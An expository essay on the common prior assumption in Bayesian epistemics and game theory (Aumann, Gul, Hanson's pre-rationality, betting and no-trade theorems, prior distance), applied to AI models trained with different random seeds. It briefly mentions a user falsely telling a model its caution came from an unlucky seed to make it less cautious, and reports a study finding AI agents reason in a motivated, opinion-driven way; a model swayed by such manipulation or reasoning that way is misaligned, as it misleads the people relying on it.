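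Even a long shared record may not bring people to agree. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, note that common priors are usually justified by shared experience, and that the established results on convergence concern people who are certain how to interpret what they see. Suppose an adviser is asked every day whether a claim is true, and says "yes" on seven days out of ten. Anna thinks the adviser says "yes" 70% of the time when a claim is true and 30% when it is false. Ben thinks the adviser says "yes" 30% of the time when a claim is true and 70% when it is false. The longer they listen, the surer Anna becomes that the claim is true and the surer Ben becomes that it is false.

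### What is a prior, if there was no earlier time?

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, distinguished two readings of the common prior assumption. On the first, a prior is what a player actually believed at some earlier time, before anyone had private information. Gul argued that the assumption is then intelligible but very strong, and that a Bayesian has no particular reason to believe it. It also implies that players once had probabilities for their own future choices, which Gul found odd. On the second reading, players have only their present beliefs about the world and about one another's beliefs, and the prior is a notational device for writing this endless series down, as Harsanyi's imaginary lottery was. Gul argued that nobody then ever held the probabilities that are assumed to be equal, so we can't tell what we would be accepting.

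Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, describe a case in which there really is a time before the agents receive their private information. Two firms may each take one soil sample from a tract of land that might contain oil. Published experiments have established how likely oil is and how samples vary with the amount of it. Before sampling, the firms have the same probabilities and know it, and afterwards their probabilities differ only because their samples do. In most situations that interest economists, however, people already have views that no known procedure produced. Dekel and Gul point out that a theorist can construct a set of states and information partitions to match a full description of these people's beliefs, but that the construction does not yield a prior. They conclude that assuming a common prior is not sensible in such situations.

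Aaronson considers the argument that two adults who seem to have different priors really have different posteriors, which they reached from one original prior by living different lives. But he recognizes that such a prior would have to contain a great deal, including probabilities for every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. Hellman (2007) objects in *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that there was never a moment when everybody had the same information, because from birth each person receives different sensations and interprets them with a different mind. If we place the shared prior before birth, there is no believer to hold it.

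Aumann replied to Gul in 1998. As Hédoin sets out the reply, Aumann granted that the earlier stage usually never happened, but thought this did not matter, because arguments from axioms always rely on hypothetical situations. He considered a family of situations that contains, for each situation in it, all those in which some of the players know less. He then laid down two conditions:

1. Players who have the same information have the same probabilities.
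2. When one player learns something and the others do not, that player conditions on it and the others' probabilities stay as they were.

If nobody has any private information, all the players have the same probabilities, by condition 1. When the players then receive their actual information, each ends up with the shared probabilities conditioned on what that player has learned, by condition 2. This is what it means to have a common prior. In the coin example, Ruth and Tom have the same uniform prior without knowing either toss. Ruth then conditions on her head, and Tom on his tail.

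This answers part of Gul's complaint, because a prior now represents what a player would believe without any private information. That belief is easy to work out for Ruth and Tom, who are each missing the result of one toss, but much harder if the private information is someone's whole upbringing.

The reply does not answer Savage and Morris. Hédoin calls it "merely formal and even tautological", because condition 1 restates the common prior assumption, so anyone who rejects the assumption will reject the condition. That seems right. Ruth and Vera saw the same toss and gave different answers, so they violate condition 1, but the theorem does not show what either of them did wrong. Aumann also said that there was no evidence, or even argument, that people could openly hold different priors. Hédoin offers sports betting as a counterexample, but it is not a strong one, because gamblers have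 different information and many of them calculate badly.

Hédoin has a better argument, about events that depend on people's choices. Suppose some set of rules did fix a single rational prior, and Ann follows them. She wants the probability that Bob will turn up to a meeting. Whether he comes depends on what he believes, and so on whether he follows the rules too, which Ann has to judge for herself. If she doubts that he does, she has no reason to expect the rules to give her the right probability for his behaviour. So even if reason did fix everyone's probabilities for coin tosses, it might not fix their probabilities for each other's choices.

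Hédoin thinks groups may nevertheless come to share priors, for example because their members know they belong to one community with one history. He also proves that players who use the same inductive standards, and expect each other to do so, can fit a model with a common prior even if they started with no prior about each other's actions. On this account, a common prior comes from the players' similarity rather than their rationality.

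### Share prices when priors differ

Morris thought it a double standard to complain that "anything can happen" when priors differ, since economists freely assume different tastes and information, which also allow almost anything. Models with different priors can make definite predictions. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, analysed traders with different expectations who cannot sell short, that is, sell shares they do not own. A share's price can then be higher than its value to anyone who had to keep it forever, because each owner hopes to sell it later to someone more optimistic.

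Morris applied this to traders learning about a new company. In a simplified version, a share pays a dollar or nothing at the end of each of two years and is then worthless. Ruth has the uniform prior, Vera has the Jeffreys prior, there are plenty of traders like each of them, and we ignore interest. Both think each payment has a probability of 1/2, so both value the share at exactly $1.

| After the first year | Ruth's value for the share | Vera's value for the share | Price |
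|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend paid | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| No dividend | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

Vera's estimate follows the record more closely than Ruth's, so traders like Vera will own the share after good news, and traders like Ruth will own it after bad news. Anyone who buys now can expect 1/2 from the first dividend, and then a share worth 3/4 or 1/3 with equal probability. That comes to 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/6, or about $1.04, and competition will push the price up to that amount. Buyers pay about four cents more than they think the dividends are worth, and none of them is making a mistake by their own standards. If all the traders had Ruth's prior, or all had Vera's, the price would be $1.

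Morris calculated the effect for a share that pays dividends forever, with interest at 5%. An asset certain to pay a dollar a year would cost $20, so Ruth and Vera would both value the risky share at $10, but it would sell for about $10.80. He also proved that if one trader is the most optimistic after every possible record of dividends, the price equals that trader's valuation. Otherwise the price always exceeds everyone's valuation, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the record grows. Private information could not produce this gap if the traders shared a prior, because the reason to trade would disappear, as it did when Bob offered Alice a bet.

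Morris compares this with companies' first sales of shares to the public. A 1991 study by Ritter found that these shares underperformed the market by an average of 17% over their first three years. The shortfall was 34% for companies less than a year old and 4% for those more than twenty years old. This fits the idea that priors matter most when there is little history to learn from. It would also fit the simpler explanation that buyers are too optimistic about young companies, and these figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

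Hellman found that a modified form of Aumann's theorem also holds. Several priors can fit one person's posteriors, but he proved that two people always have exactly one "balanced" pair of priors to compare. In this pair, averaging the second person's posteriors, weighted by the first person's prior, gives the second person's prior, and vice versa. If the average values of a share under these two priors are five cents apart, and the two people's valuations are common knowledge, then those valuations also differ by exactly five cents. When the two priors are the same, the valuations are equal, which is Aumann's result.

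### Three claims under one name

People who argue about the common prior assumption often have different claims in mind. One is that reason requires it, so that if two agents have the same information and different probabilities, at least one of them is irrational. Aumann's remarks about tastes and expert advice support this claim, and Savage's theory and the case of Ruth and Vera count against it. No one in this debate has found a rule that tells Ruth and Vera which prior to use, so the claim remains unproved. (Hanson (2006) argues for a common prior in another way, from what agents believe about the origins of their priors.)

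A different claim is that the assumption is useful in a model. An economist studying how private information affects an insurance market has good reason to remove every other source of disagreement. The example of the game that both players expect to win is an argument of this kind, and Hédoin suggests that the most charitable reading of Aumann's reply to Gul is as a defence of economists' methods. Whether the assumption is useful depends on the question. It suits the example of the oil firms, but it would hide what Morris wanted to explain about new shares.

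The claim can also be descriptive, meaning that the members of some actual group do update the same prior. This is hard to believe of human beings, for the reasons Hellman gives. Economists such as Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, have restated the assumption in terms of present beliefs, so that it no longer refers to an earlier time.

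Copies of one AI model might have a common prior whether or not rationality requires one. Suppose a programmer writes a forecasting program that starts from the Jeffreys prior, and runs a thousand copies of it, each of which records different tosses of the same coin. The copies have a common prior because the programmer copied the program, and they would have one even if the prior were absurd. A proof that rationality allows many priors, or only one, would not change the prior that any program starts from.

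Gul's difficulty hardly arises either, because each copy actually goes through an earlier stage, between starting to run and recording its first toss. A language model is a harder case than this program, because nobody writes a prior into it. Any prior it has is a by-product of training.

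## Can agents who know where their priors came from keep different ones?

If a language model's prior is a by-product of training, knowing how it arose might give the model a reason to doubt it. Aaronson raises a similar question about people. He considers tracing differences in their priors back to differences in experience, and notes that this might eventually lead back to DNA. He then asks how much confidence you should place in an opinion if you know that, with different genes, you would hold the opposite one.

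In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, the economist Hanson (2006) turned this worry into a formal argument for common priors. Aumann's defence rests on the claim that people with the same information should have the same probabilities, whereas Hanson assumes only that each agent's beliefs about how the priors arose meet a consistency requirement.

### A prior over priors

In Aumann's model, each agent's prior is the same in every state, so everyone knows everyone's prior. Hanson points out that this leaves agents unable to reason about where their priors came from. If there were a gene for optimism, a woman might think she had an even chance of inheriting her mother's optimism gene or her father's pessimism gene, and that her sister independently had the same chances. Aumann's model cannot represent this belief, because it has no state in which she has the other gene and therefore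 a different prior.

Hanson puts the standard model inside a larger one, with these parts:

- ω is an ordinary state of the world, and an event *E* is a set of such states.
- *p*<sub>i</sub> is the prior of agent *i*, and the list *p* = (*p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>) gives the priors of all *N* agents.
- A pre-state is a pair (ω, *p*), which settles both what the world is like and who has which prior.
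- *q*<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s pre-prior, a probability distribution over pre-states. It describes what agent *i* would have believed before learning who got which prior.

Hanson's condition, which he calls pre-rationality, is

*q*<sub>i</sub>(*E* | *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>) = *p*<sub>i</sub>(*E*).

The left side is the probability of *E* under agent *i*'s pre-prior, given which prior each agent received. The right side is the probability of *E* under agent *i*'s actual prior. So the agent's prior must equal its pre-prior conditioned on which prior each agent received.

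The only prior on the right side is agent *i*'s own. Once *p*<sub>i</sub> is fixed, changing the other agents' priors cannot change the left side, so agent *i* must regard those priors as carrying no further information about *E*. But the condition does require *E* to be more likely, under the pre-prior, if agent *i* received a prior that gave *E* a higher probability.

Suppose agent *i* has prior *P*, agent *j* has prior *P*′, and agent *i* thinks *E* would have been just as likely if the two had received each other's priors. The condition sets the probability of *E* to *P*(*E*) in the actual case and to *P*′(*E*) in the swapped case. Agent *i* thinks these are equal, so *P*(*E*) = *P*′(*E*).

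In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they attribute this to their priors. If they satisfy the condition, neither can think that nature was equally likely to have switched their priors whatever the size of the universe. Each must think that he would have leaned towards a finite universe only where a finite universe really was more likely, and that the other's prior correlates with the truth only so far as it varies with his own. Genetics doesn't support these beliefs, because Mendel's rules apply equally to both astronomers, and the genes they inherit don't depend on the size of the universe. In a later blog post, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson summed up what such a person has to believe as "my prior had special origins."

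### Two models, two seeds

Suppose a developer trains two models with the same code and data, using a randomly chosen seed for each. Let *E* be the event that a certain bridge closes for repairs next year. The first model's prior gives *E* a probability of 0.3, and the second's gives it 0.5. Both models still give these numbers after reading the complete record of their training, though both accept that the seed has nothing to do with the bridge.

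Hanson's condition has a version for agents with background information *B*, which here is the training record: *q*<sub>i</sub>(*E* | *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>, *B*) = *p*<sub>i</sub>(*E* | *B*). Call the two priors *L* (for low) and *H* (for high). If the seed is irrelevant to the bridge, the first model's pre-prior must satisfy

*q*<sub>1</sub>(*E* | *p*<sub>1</sub> = *L*, *p*<sub>2</sub> = *H*, *B*) = *q*<sub>1</sub>(*E* | *p*<sub>1</sub> = *H*, *p*<sub>2</sub> = *L*, *B*).

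The condition makes the left side 0.3 and the right side 0.5. No pre-prior can make them equal, so the models must give up one of the numbers, the belief that the seed is irrelevant, or the condition itself.

The table gives the probabilities that a pre-prior would need to assign to *E* for each possible result of the two runs. Here *x* stands for any single number.

| Numbers the seeds produce (first model, second model) | Needed for the first model to keep its number | Needed for the second model to keep its number | Needed if the seed is irrelevant |
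|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | *x* |
| 0.3, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | *x* |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | *x* |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | *x* |

To keep its prior of 0.3, the first model has to believe that the random number generator's choice for its own run was evidence about the state of the bridge, but that the choice for the other run was not. The second model has to believe the reverse. This is the kind of origin dispute that Hanson's title refers to, and in this case both models' beliefs are absurd.

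The argument does not cover every event or every difference between models. Whether the first model will pass a test next week depends on its seed, so the two models could reasonably disagree about that. If the seed had also decided which documents each model read, the models might disagree partly because they had different information. How much real seeds change a model's probabilities is an empirical question.

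### A prior that nobody held

The argument has received little attention in journals. Hanson counted 17 citations twelve years after publication. Much of the detailed criticism is on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, where Hanson joined the discussion.

In *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, the AI researcher Abram Demski objects that an ordinary agent has no pre-prior. A theorist adds one to state the condition, so it is unclear why the agent should care about meeting it. Demski still thinks something is wrong with a robot that knows its prior is partly random noise and ignores this, even though the robot breaks no law of probability. Hanson appeals to the similar intuition that if you learned someone had used a brain probe to randomly change your prior a few minutes ago, you would want to undo the change. But a newly trained model has no earlier prior to go back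 to.

With AI, though, somebody did have beliefs before the prior existed. Before the two runs, the developer may have given the bridge a 0.4 chance of closing, whatever the seeds turned out to be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "prior": a component that the designer builds into an agent, and the designer's own uncertainty. On that account, the component is part of what one evaluates, and one evaluates it against the designer's uncertainty. The developer's beliefs could therefore serve as a pre-prior. The condition would then be a test that she applies to her models, though it may still be unclear why her standpoint should bind them.

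Hanson does not assume that agents share a pre-prior, and his condition compares each agent's pre-prior only with that agent's own prior. In the example, one model's belief that swapping the seeds would make no difference to the bridge is enough to rule out the pair of numbers. The models could still formally satisfy the condition if the first were certain that it would have assigned 0.3 under any seed, and the second that it would have assigned 0.5, because neither would then give the swap any probability. Siblings might be able to defend similar certainty about their own priors, since nobody can rerun a conception, but the two models can't, because their training record shows that the other seed produces the other number.

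### Changing the starting point

Wei Dai worked through a simpler case in *Reunderstanding Robin Hanson's Pre-Rationality*. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether an AI will give a second coin a 0.6 or a 0.4 chance of landing heads. The two tosses are independent, as the programmer insists, but a pre-prior can satisfy the condition only if it treats them as correlated.

In the discussion, Hanson advised changing the prior to whatever the condition requires. Dai replied that this changes nothing. The AI's most natural pre-prior gives heads a probability of 0.6 however the first coin landed, which matches the prior it has. The pre-prior and the prior conflict only in the case that did not happen, where the AI's prior would have been 0.4. The two seed-trained models are in the same position. Each can treat its own number as correct and the number it would have had under the other seed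 as the error, so neither changes. I think this is the most serious gap in Hanson's argument as practical advice. Hanson answered, in a reply to Demski, that he had proposed one more constraint on rational belief, and that a complete procedure for becoming rational is too much to ask for all at once.

In *Reflections on Pre-Rationality*, Dai suggested how his AI could move to 0.5. The version that assigns 0.6 and the version that would have assigned 0.4 are mirror images, so each can infer that if it moved to 0.5, the other would too. Symmetry singles out 0.5 in this case, but it doesn't determine a compromise between 0.3 and 0.5. Averaging those probabilities gives 0.4, while averaging the logarithms of their odds gives about 0.396. One commenter noted that the second method gives the same result whether the agents average before or after they update on shared evidence.

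Averaging the two models' probabilities, 0.3 and 0.5, helps a developer who cannot tell which model is better. Suppose we score each probability by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the bridge closes and 0 if it stays open, so that lower scores are better. If the bridge closes, the two models' scores average 0.37, and 0.4 scores 0.36. If it stays open, the figures are 0.17 and 0.16. Either way, the developer does better by using 0.4 than by picking a model at random, on average. But by the first model's own probability, moving from 0.3 to 0.4 worsens its expected score from 0.21 to 0.22. Averaging also removes only the noise between seeds, so if both numbers are worthless, their average is too.

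Some philosophers would tell the first model to keep its prior. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, discusses people who learn that they hold their religious beliefs only because of the community they grew up in. She argues that if the evidence permits more than one rational answer, they need not give up their beliefs because of this discovery. If rationality required them to set aside their own reasoning and ask whether they would probably be right, a perfectly rational hermit who had thought the question through alone in a cave would also count as irrational, since he too knows that the same evidence supports the opposite answer. She accepts the odd consequence that you should refuse a pill that would give you different but equally rational standards of reasoning, yet needn't worry if you find out that you have already taken one. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness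 Objection*, argues that her appeal to each person's own standards does not remove the arbitrariness.

A related tradition doubts that agents should have to justify their starting points. Stewart and Sterkenburg, in *Peirce, Pedigree, Probability*, describe the philosopher Isaac Levi's view that once an agent has committed itself to certain probabilities, its original grounds for adopting them no longer matter, and only changes need justifying. To question all its probabilities at once, the agent would need another standpoint, which by assumption it does not accept. Stewart and Sterkenburg class the common prior assumption as a demand about pedigree, because it makes the standing of an agent's present probabilities depend on where they came from. Levi's view only partly defends the seed-trained models' keeping different priors, however, since he holds that agents should revise their commitments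 when they can improve them.

A commenter on Dai's post raised a different objection. Suppose a lottery gives away kits for building AIs. Riana wins one and builds an AI that gives any lottery ticket a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. Had the draw gone differently, superstitious Sally would have won the kit, and her AI would have given her next ticket a 1 in 10 chance. Riana's AI knows all this, so it fails Hanson's condition, but moving towards Sally's number would be foolish. Hanson agreed that an agent who reasonably thinks "a crazy programmer would have given me crazy beliefs" is not pre-rational as he defined it. He said he was addressing people who commonly believe that none of them is crazy.

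This concession means the condition cannot apply to every rational agent in every case. It does little to justify different priors for the two models, because there are no grounds for saying that either came from a worse process. A poor record on past questions would be a reason to prefer the other model, but it would be evidence that both could take into account.

Dai also asked whether the argument proves too much. An agent's values have accidental origins too, so by the same reasoning all agents should have the same utility function, which he thought absurd. Hanson answered that values are about the agent, whereas beliefs are about the world and so should not change when only the believer changes. Aumann distinguished probabilities from tastes in much the same way.

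### An origin on file

Hanson's result applies to agents who agree enough about where their priors came from, but people rarely have much evidence about that. Developers of an AI model can save its training code, data and random seed. They can also retrain the model with another seed and see what it would have output, which gives them actual examples of the counterfactual versions that were only hypothetical for Hanson.

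A model may not know where its priors came from. Training does not automatically give it a record of its own history, so it has to learn that history from its context and decide whether to trust the source. It has reason to be careful about what it is told, because a user who wanted it to be less cautious could falsely claim that its caution came from an unlucky random seed.

A true record of its training might not persuade an agent either. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) measured AI agents' opinions by having them compare propositions in pairs, then compared their conclusions when a question's framing fitted those opinions and when it went against them. The conclusions differed in line with the opinions, and the gap was widest in medicine, where the opinions were furthest apart. The experiment did not involve training records, but an agent might show the same bias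 when reading about its own origins.

Developers can change a model's priors directly instead of persuading it to change them. Demski imagines that cosmic rays occasionally alter a robot's beliefs, and that its designers have built it to repair them when it finds evidence of a hit. A developer could correct for the effects of random seeds in a similar way, by training several models with different seeds, averaging their probabilities, and fine-tuning each model towards the average.

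## Can one tell from present beliefs whether agents share a prior?

A developer can look up how an AI model was trained, but most agents have no such record, and an observer sees only their present credences. Gul objected that there may not even have been an earlier stage at which they held a prior. Game theorists have therefore looked for a test that uses only present beliefs.

Agents who share a prior can still have different credences in the same claim, as Ruth and Tom did when they reached 2/3 and 1/3, so comparing those credences is not enough. Bonanno and Nehring point out that it is enough when everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, because a common prior then means identical beliefs. If the agents have private information, the test has to use their beliefs about each other.

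### Two inspectors and four numbers

Suppose Iris and Karl each test one sample from the same batch of cement. Each sample passes or fails, and neither inspector sees the other's result. In Harsanyi's terms, the result an inspector sees is that inspector's type. Four numbers describe what they believe about each other:

- *x*<sub>1</sub> is Iris's credence that Karl's sample passed if hers passed, and *x*<sub>2</sub> is her credence in this if hers failed.
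- *y*<sub>1</sub> is Karl's credence that Iris's sample passed if his passed, and *y*<sub>2</sub> is his credence in this if his failed.

A common prior would have to give a probability to each of the four combinations of results:

| | Karl's sample passes | Karl's sample fails |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's sample passes | *a* | *b* |
| Iris's sample fails | *c* | *d* |

Write odds(*x*) for *x*/(1 − *x*). If Iris's sample passed, she is in the top row, so conditioning makes odds(*x*<sub>1</sub>) equal to *a*/*b*. Likewise odds(*x*<sub>2</sub>) is *c*/*d*, odds(*y*<sub>1</sub>) is *a*/*c* and odds(*y*<sub>2</sub>) is *b*/*d*. Dividing Iris's two odds gives *ad*/*bc*, and dividing Karl's gives *ad*/*bc* as well. So if the two share a prior,

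odds(*x*<sub>1</sub>)/odds(*x*<sub>2</sub>) = odds(*y*<sub>1</sub>)/odds(*y*<sub>2</sub>).

The converse holds when all four credences lie strictly between 0 and 1. One can choose *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to match *x*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>, and the equation then guarantees that they also match *x*<sub>2</sub>.

If *x*<sub>1</sub> = *y*<sub>1</sub> = 0.75 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = *y*<sub>2</sub> = 0.25, each inspector's odds are 3 and 1/3, so both ratios are 9 and a common prior exists. This prior gives probability 3/8 to two passes, 3/8 to two failures and 1/8 to each mixed result. If *y*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 instead, Iris's ratio is still 9 but Karl's is 3, so no common prior exists. The ratio measures how closely the two results are linked, so in the second case Iris thinks the link is stronger than Karl does.

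At any moment Iris holds only one of her two credences. The other is what she would have believed after the opposite result, and the model assumes that Karl knows both. To get the other credence from a person, we have to ask them to imagine having seen something else. If Iris were a program, we could run a fresh copy on the other result and read off its credence.

### A bet that everyone expects to win

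If *y*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, somebody could offer Iris and Karl this contract:

| | Karl's sample passes | Karl's sample fails |
|---|---|---|
| Iris's sample passes | Karl pays Iris $21 | Iris pays Karl $51 |
| Iris's sample fails | Iris pays Karl $27 | Karl pays Iris $13 |

If her sample passed, Iris expects 0.75 × 21 − 0.25 × 51 = $3. If it failed, she expects 0.75 × 13 − 0.25 × 27 = $3. Karl expects 0.5 × 27 − 0.5 × 21 = $3 after a pass and 0.25 × 51 − 0.75 × 13 = $3 after a failure. So whatever the results, each expects to win $3 from the other, and this is common knowledge.

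A finite model has a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that every agent expects to win. With more than two agents, a bet is any set of payments that add up to zero in every state. In *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors* (2012), Hellman credits Morris and Feinberg with independent proofs and Bonanno and Nehring with a proof for two agents, and calls Samet's proof the most accessible.

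One half of the theorem is easy, because under a common prior the expected winnings add up to zero, as in Aumann's game, so they cannot all be positive. The other half starts from the set of all priors that fit Iris's credences, which are the mixtures, in any proportions, of what she believes after a pass and what she believes after a failure. Karl has a set of the same kind. Both sets are convex, meaning that each contains every mixture of its members, so if they have no member in common, a flat boundary separates them. That boundary gives a list of payments, one for each state, with a positive average under all of Iris's priors and a negative average under all of Karl's. Whatever Iris saw, her present credences are one of the priors that fit her, so she expects to gain if Karl makes her those payments. Karl likewise expects to gain by making them.

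Aumann's theorem would not have shown that Iris and Karl lack a common prior. It concerns events whose probabilities are common knowledge, and apart from certainties and impossibilities, no event about the two samples has a probability that stays the same for both inspectors whatever they saw. Bonanno and Nehring illustrate this limitation with an example of Gul's. One person knows whether it is raining. Another does not, and gives rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. The first person thinks the second is equally likely to hold either opinion, whether or not it is raining, and all of this is common knowledge. If the two shared a prior, the 0.4 opinion would be more common on dry days, so the first person would have to think it more likely when it was dry than when it was raining. Bonanno and Nehring construct a quantity whose expected value is always 0.11 for the first person and 0.12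 for the second. If a ticket paid this quantity in dollars, the first person would sell it to the second for 11.5 cents, and both would expect to gain.

The easy half of the theorem is closely related to Milgrom and Stokey's 1982 no-trade theorem. If traders share a prior and have no reason to trade except the private information they have since received, they cannot have common knowledge that they all expect to gain. If it is common knowledge that they want to trade, their valuations are the same. The no-trade theorem does not exclude trade for other reasons, such as a farmer wanting to get rid of a risk.

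*Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives another test that also finds the prior, using agents' estimates of one another's estimates. Suppose Iris says how likely it is that both samples passed, Karl says what he expects her answer to be, Iris says what she expects Karl's answer to be, and so on. Their answers converge to one number, and they also converge if Karl goes first. A common prior exists exactly when the two limits are equal for every quantity the agents could be asked about. With the original four credences, both sequences converge to 3/8, the prior probability that both samples passed. When *y*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5, the limit is about 0.27 if Iris goes first and about 0.21 if Karl does.

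### Different starting points can leave no trace

These tests show whether present credences could have come from one prior, and agents can pass them without having started from the same one. In an example of Hellman's, there are eight states. One player initially gives 1/9 to each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 to each of the other two. The second initially gives 1/16 to each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 to each of the rest. The first player then learns which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each player's prior was even within each of that player's groups, so their posteriors are the same as a uniform prior would have given, and there is no bet that both always expect to win. Hellman concludes that anyone who wants to know how far people can disagree is "better off ignoring the historical priors".

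That is good advice about players who already have their information. But anyone who could restart both players without that information would see that one gives state 1 a probability of 1/9 and the other 1/16. A developer can do this with two programs, and may find a difference that does not show in the programs' present credences. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because agents who share a prior and condition on what they learn always pass. If they fail, either their priors differ or they have updated wrongly.

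### How rare are common priors?

Three of the four numbers for Iris and Karl can be anything strictly between 0 and 1, but a common prior then requires the fourth to take exactly one value. If someone chose all four at random, the chance of hitting that value would be zero. *Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (Nyarko, 2010) proves that, in general, the beliefs consistent with a common prior have measure zero among all the beliefs players could have about one another's types. Their share of the available dimensions also shrinks as the number of players grows. If each player has two types, two players need four numbers to describe their beliefs, and a common prior has three free numbers. For ten players, the figures are 10,220 and 1,023.

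Hellman and Samet showed that the answer depends on which states each agent can distinguish. Two states are linked if some agent cannot distinguish them, and that agent's posterior then fixes the ratio of the two states' prior probabilities. Suppose there are only three states, Iris cannot tell the first from the second, and Karl cannot tell the second from the third. Iris's credences fix one ratio and Karl's the other, so any credences fit a common prior. In the cement example, the links between the four states form a loop, alternating between Iris and Karl. A common prior then requires the ratios around the loop to multiply to 1, which is the odds equation again.

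Hellman and Samet call a structure in which such conflicts cannot arise "tight". In every other finite structure, the beliefs with a common prior are nowhere dense, meaning roughly that they don't fill even a small region of the possible beliefs. Harsanyi's models, in which any type of one player can meet any type of another, are tight only if they are trivial.

These results would matter a great deal if agents got their beliefs at random. They have little bearing on copies of one forecasting program, whose shared prior did not arise by chance. An exact equation is also useless as a practical test when the data are inexact. If Karl reports 0.74 where the equation requires 0.75, he fails the test, although he may only have made a rounding error.

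### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that asking agents questions about each other, however many, cannot reveal that their priors differ. In his example, an asset is worth either $1 or $2. The seller gives the lower value a probability of 2/3 and the buyer gives it 1/3. Neither has private information, and all of this is common knowledge. They have no common prior, and both would gladly trade at $1.50, because the seller values the asset at 4/3 dollars and the buyer at 5/3.

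Lipman then builds models in which the two agents share a prior but look the same as before to anyone who checks only a fixed number of steps. The smallest interesting one has eight equally likely states. The asset is worth $1 in L1 to L4 and $2 in H1 to H4.

| States the seller cannot tell apart | Seller's credence in $1 | States the buyer cannot tell apart | Buyer's credence in $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
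| L1, L2, H1 | 2/3 | L1, H1, H2 | 1/3 |
| L3, L4, H2 | 2/3 | L2, H3, H4 | 1/3 |
| H3, H4 | 0 | L3, L4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is L1. The seller says 2/3, the buyer says 1/3, and each is certain of the other's number, as in the original case. The difference appears one step later, because the seller thinks the state might be L2, in which case the buyer would think it might be H3, where the seller would know that the asset was worth $2. Each doubling of the number of states postpones the difference by one more step, so it can be postponed by any number of steps.

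Lipman found that in finite models, beliefs about beliefs up to any fixed depth show only whether the agents' priors have a common support, that is, whether they give positive probability to the same states. So the trade in the original example could result from either different priors or a lack of common knowledge, and no finite series of questions can distinguish the two.

So for any beliefs and any finite depth, there are beliefs with a common prior that match them to that depth. This is compatible with Hellman and Samet's seemingly opposite result, because they kept the set of states fixed, whereas Lipman adds new ones. Lipman also warns that beliefs that match to a great depth can still lead to very different behaviour.

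For a developer with two copies of a program, the extra states are possible inputs. If she decides what each copy may receive and tells both, the list of states is fixed and a test like the one for Iris and Karl can work. If she doesn't know what they have read, private information could explain any gap between their credences, just as it could in a transcript of their conversation.

### Almost common priors

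If exact equality is too much to ask, it helps to know how much harm a small departure does. Hellman measures the departure by the *prior distance*. For two agents, take all the priors that fit the first agent's present credences and all those that fit the second's, and find the closest pair. Add up the differences between them, ignoring signs, and divide by two. For Iris and Karl with *y*<sub>1</sub> at 0.5, the closest pair is:

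| Results | Prior that fits Iris | Prior that fits Karl |
|---|---|---|
| Both samples pass | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Only Iris's passes | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Only Karl's passes | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Both samples fail | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two rows differ by 1/12 each, so the prior distance is 1/12. Hellman proved that, among bets in which each agent's best and worst payoffs are at most $2 apart, there is one from which every agent always expects to gain more than a given amount if and only if the prior distance is greater than that amount. In the cement contract, the payoffs range from a loss of $51 to a gain of $21, a spread of $72, or 36 times as large. Since 36 × 1/12 is 3, no contract with that spread could always give both inspectors an expected gain of more than $3.

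The distance also limits open disagreement. If two agents have common knowledge of their probabilities for an event, those probabilities differ by at most the prior distance. When the distance is zero, this is Aumann's theorem. Ruth and Vera reach the limit, since their probabilities for the next toss, 2/3 and 3/4, differ by 1/12, which is also their prior distance for that toss. A distance of one in a billion would hardly matter, since each side could expect to gain a dollar only from a bet with about a billion dollars at stake. These limits answer the complaint that anything can happen once priors differ, at least for bets and open disagreements.

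Hellman also proved that the distance never grows as agents learn more, and that it falls to zero after a limited number of steps in which somebody learns something new. For two agents, the limit is the number of states, minus the total number of groups in their two partitions, plus one, no matter how far apart they began.

This is less encouraging than it sounds. For Ruth and Vera and the next toss, there are two states and two groups, so the limit is a single step, but the only thing left to learn is how the coin lands. Once Ruth has seen it, Vera's 3/4 can serve as a common prior, because Ruth's certainty fits any prior that gives what she saw a positive probability. They still have different views of the coin, and the difference would show again on the toss after that.

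### What agreement costs without a common prior

A conversation also brings agents new information, so Hellman's limit can be turned into a number of messages. Nayebi introduced a framework for this in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) and gave sharper bounds in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026). There, *N* agents, human or AI, discuss *M* quantities, such as how harmful or honest an answer is. They talk until all their estimates of each quantity are within ε of one another, with a small probability δ of failure. They need not start with a common prior.

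In the procedure Nayebi analyses, the agents exchange estimates until their posteriors fit some common prior. They then condition on that prior and continue with Aaronson's protocol. If each quantity depends on *D* possible states, the total number of messages is at most of the order of

*MN*<sup>2</sup>*D* + *M*<sup>3</sup>*N*<sup>7</sup>/(ε<sup>2</sup>δ<sup>2</sup>).

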